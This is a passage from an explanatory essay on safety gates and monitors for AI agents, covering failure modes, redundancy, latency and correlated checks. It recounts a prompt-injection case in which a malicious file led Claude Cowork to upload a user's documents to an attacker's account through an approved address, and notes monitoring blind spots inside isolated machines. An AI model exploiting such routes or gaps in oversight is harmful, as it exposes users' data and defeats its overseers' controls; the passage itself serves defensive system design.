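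Whether a gate should fail open or closed therefore depends on the action. Emails can wait two hours in a queue, so the office's email gate should fail closed. Tallam applies the same rule to every agent action, so none may proceed unless each relevant control has explicitly allowed it. A monitor that only samples messages can fail open. After an outage in June 2025, Google chose to fail open for Service Control, which checks requests to its cloud services. In its incident report, which Ventrata reproduced on a status page, Google promises that the service will keep handling requests when a check fails.

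Cloudflare now tries a third option first, which it calls "fail stale", in which the software keeps using the last configuration that worked. Where that isn't possible, its engineers choose between failing open and failing closed case by case. If a permission gate uses stale rules, however, a permission revoked this morning may still work this afternoon.

Running several copies of the gate protects against some failures. A gate that works 99.9% of the time is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Two copies that failed independently would be down at the same time for less than three seconds. But copies that read the same rules can fail together. Google's report, quoted by Willison (2025), describes a policy change with blank fields that reached every region within seconds and crashed Service Control in all of them. Google had introduced the faulty code region by region, but no policy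 had triggered it until then. A team should therefore introduce new rules as gradually as new code, starting with one copy of the gate.

It also helps to put only what needs the gate behind it. The first version of Claude Cowork ran the whole agent inside its virtual machine, so if the machine failed to start, the user couldn't use Cowork at all. Anthropic moved the agent's main loop outside and left code execution inside. The agent can now help the user find the fault while the machine is down, and the code it runs is still confined.

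### Delay, attacks and blind spots

Central gates can become slow, as Airlock's coordinator did with 63 agents. Tallam measured single-digit microseconds for a decision based on written rules, but a language model may take seconds. If the company's 100,000 calls arrive within an eight-hour day, the gate must handle about 3.5 calls per second. At two seconds per check, that would keep an average of about seven copies of the model busy (3.5 × 2), and the company would need spare copies for busy periods. Written rules should therefore settle as many calls as possible, with a model checking only the rest.

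A gate that all traffic passes through is also an obvious target. Cowork's network proxy allowed connections only to approved addresses, including Anthropic's own service, which Cowork needs to work. An outside researcher showed that instructions in a malicious file could get Claude to upload the user's documents to that address with an attacker's key. Because the address was approved, the proxy let the files through to the attacker's account. Anthropic fixed this by accepting only requests that carry the session's token, and concluded that approving an address means approving everything anyone can do there.

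Isolation can also hide activity from the people defending the system. Companies that installed Cowork found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside its virtual machine. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, but that doesn't replace live monitoring. A team that closes every route except the gated one should make sure its monitors still receive the data they need.

### One small gate or several independent checks?

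Saltzer and Schroeder, like Anderson, wanted a protection mechanism small enough to inspect completely, a principle they called economy of mechanism. Their principle of separation of privilege favours a lock that needs two keys over a lock that needs one. A team with a limited budget may have to choose between perfecting one gate and adding a second.

One small gate is better when the rule is exact. Software can check whether a recipient is on a list or whether a permit has already been used, and a team can test that code thoroughly. A second copy of the same check would add little protection and could itself fail. If five gates each work 99.9% of the time, fail independently and block work when they fail, at least one will be blocking work for about 3.6 hours a month, compared with 43 minutes for a single gate.

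Anthropic found that, across its products, widely used isolation software held up while its own custom proxy failed. A large component that many attackers have tried to break may be safer than a small, new one, unless the team actually verifies the small one.

Several checks are more useful when each has to make an uncertain judgement, such as whether an invoice is genuine. If two checks each miss a share *m* of attacks and their misses have correlation ρ, the share that gets past both is

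*m*² + ρ*m*(1 − *m*).

If two checks each miss 10% of attacks, together they let through 1% when their misses are independent, but 5.5% when their misses have a correlation of 0.5. Two copies of one model reading the same text will probably do little better than one copy.

Auto mode gives its two checks different information to make them less alike. One looks for hostile instructions in what tools return. The other reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, so text on a web page can't reach it directly. Anthropic argues that getting past both is much harder than getting past either one, but it doesn't report how often both miss the same attack.

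A system can combine the two principles if a small gate holds the credential and enforces the exact rules, while the less reliable checks can only refuse. An error in one of those checks may block a legitimate email, but it can't release one that the small gate would have stopped. The team can rely on the gate's rules after verifying only the gate, and can replace the other checks as better models appear.
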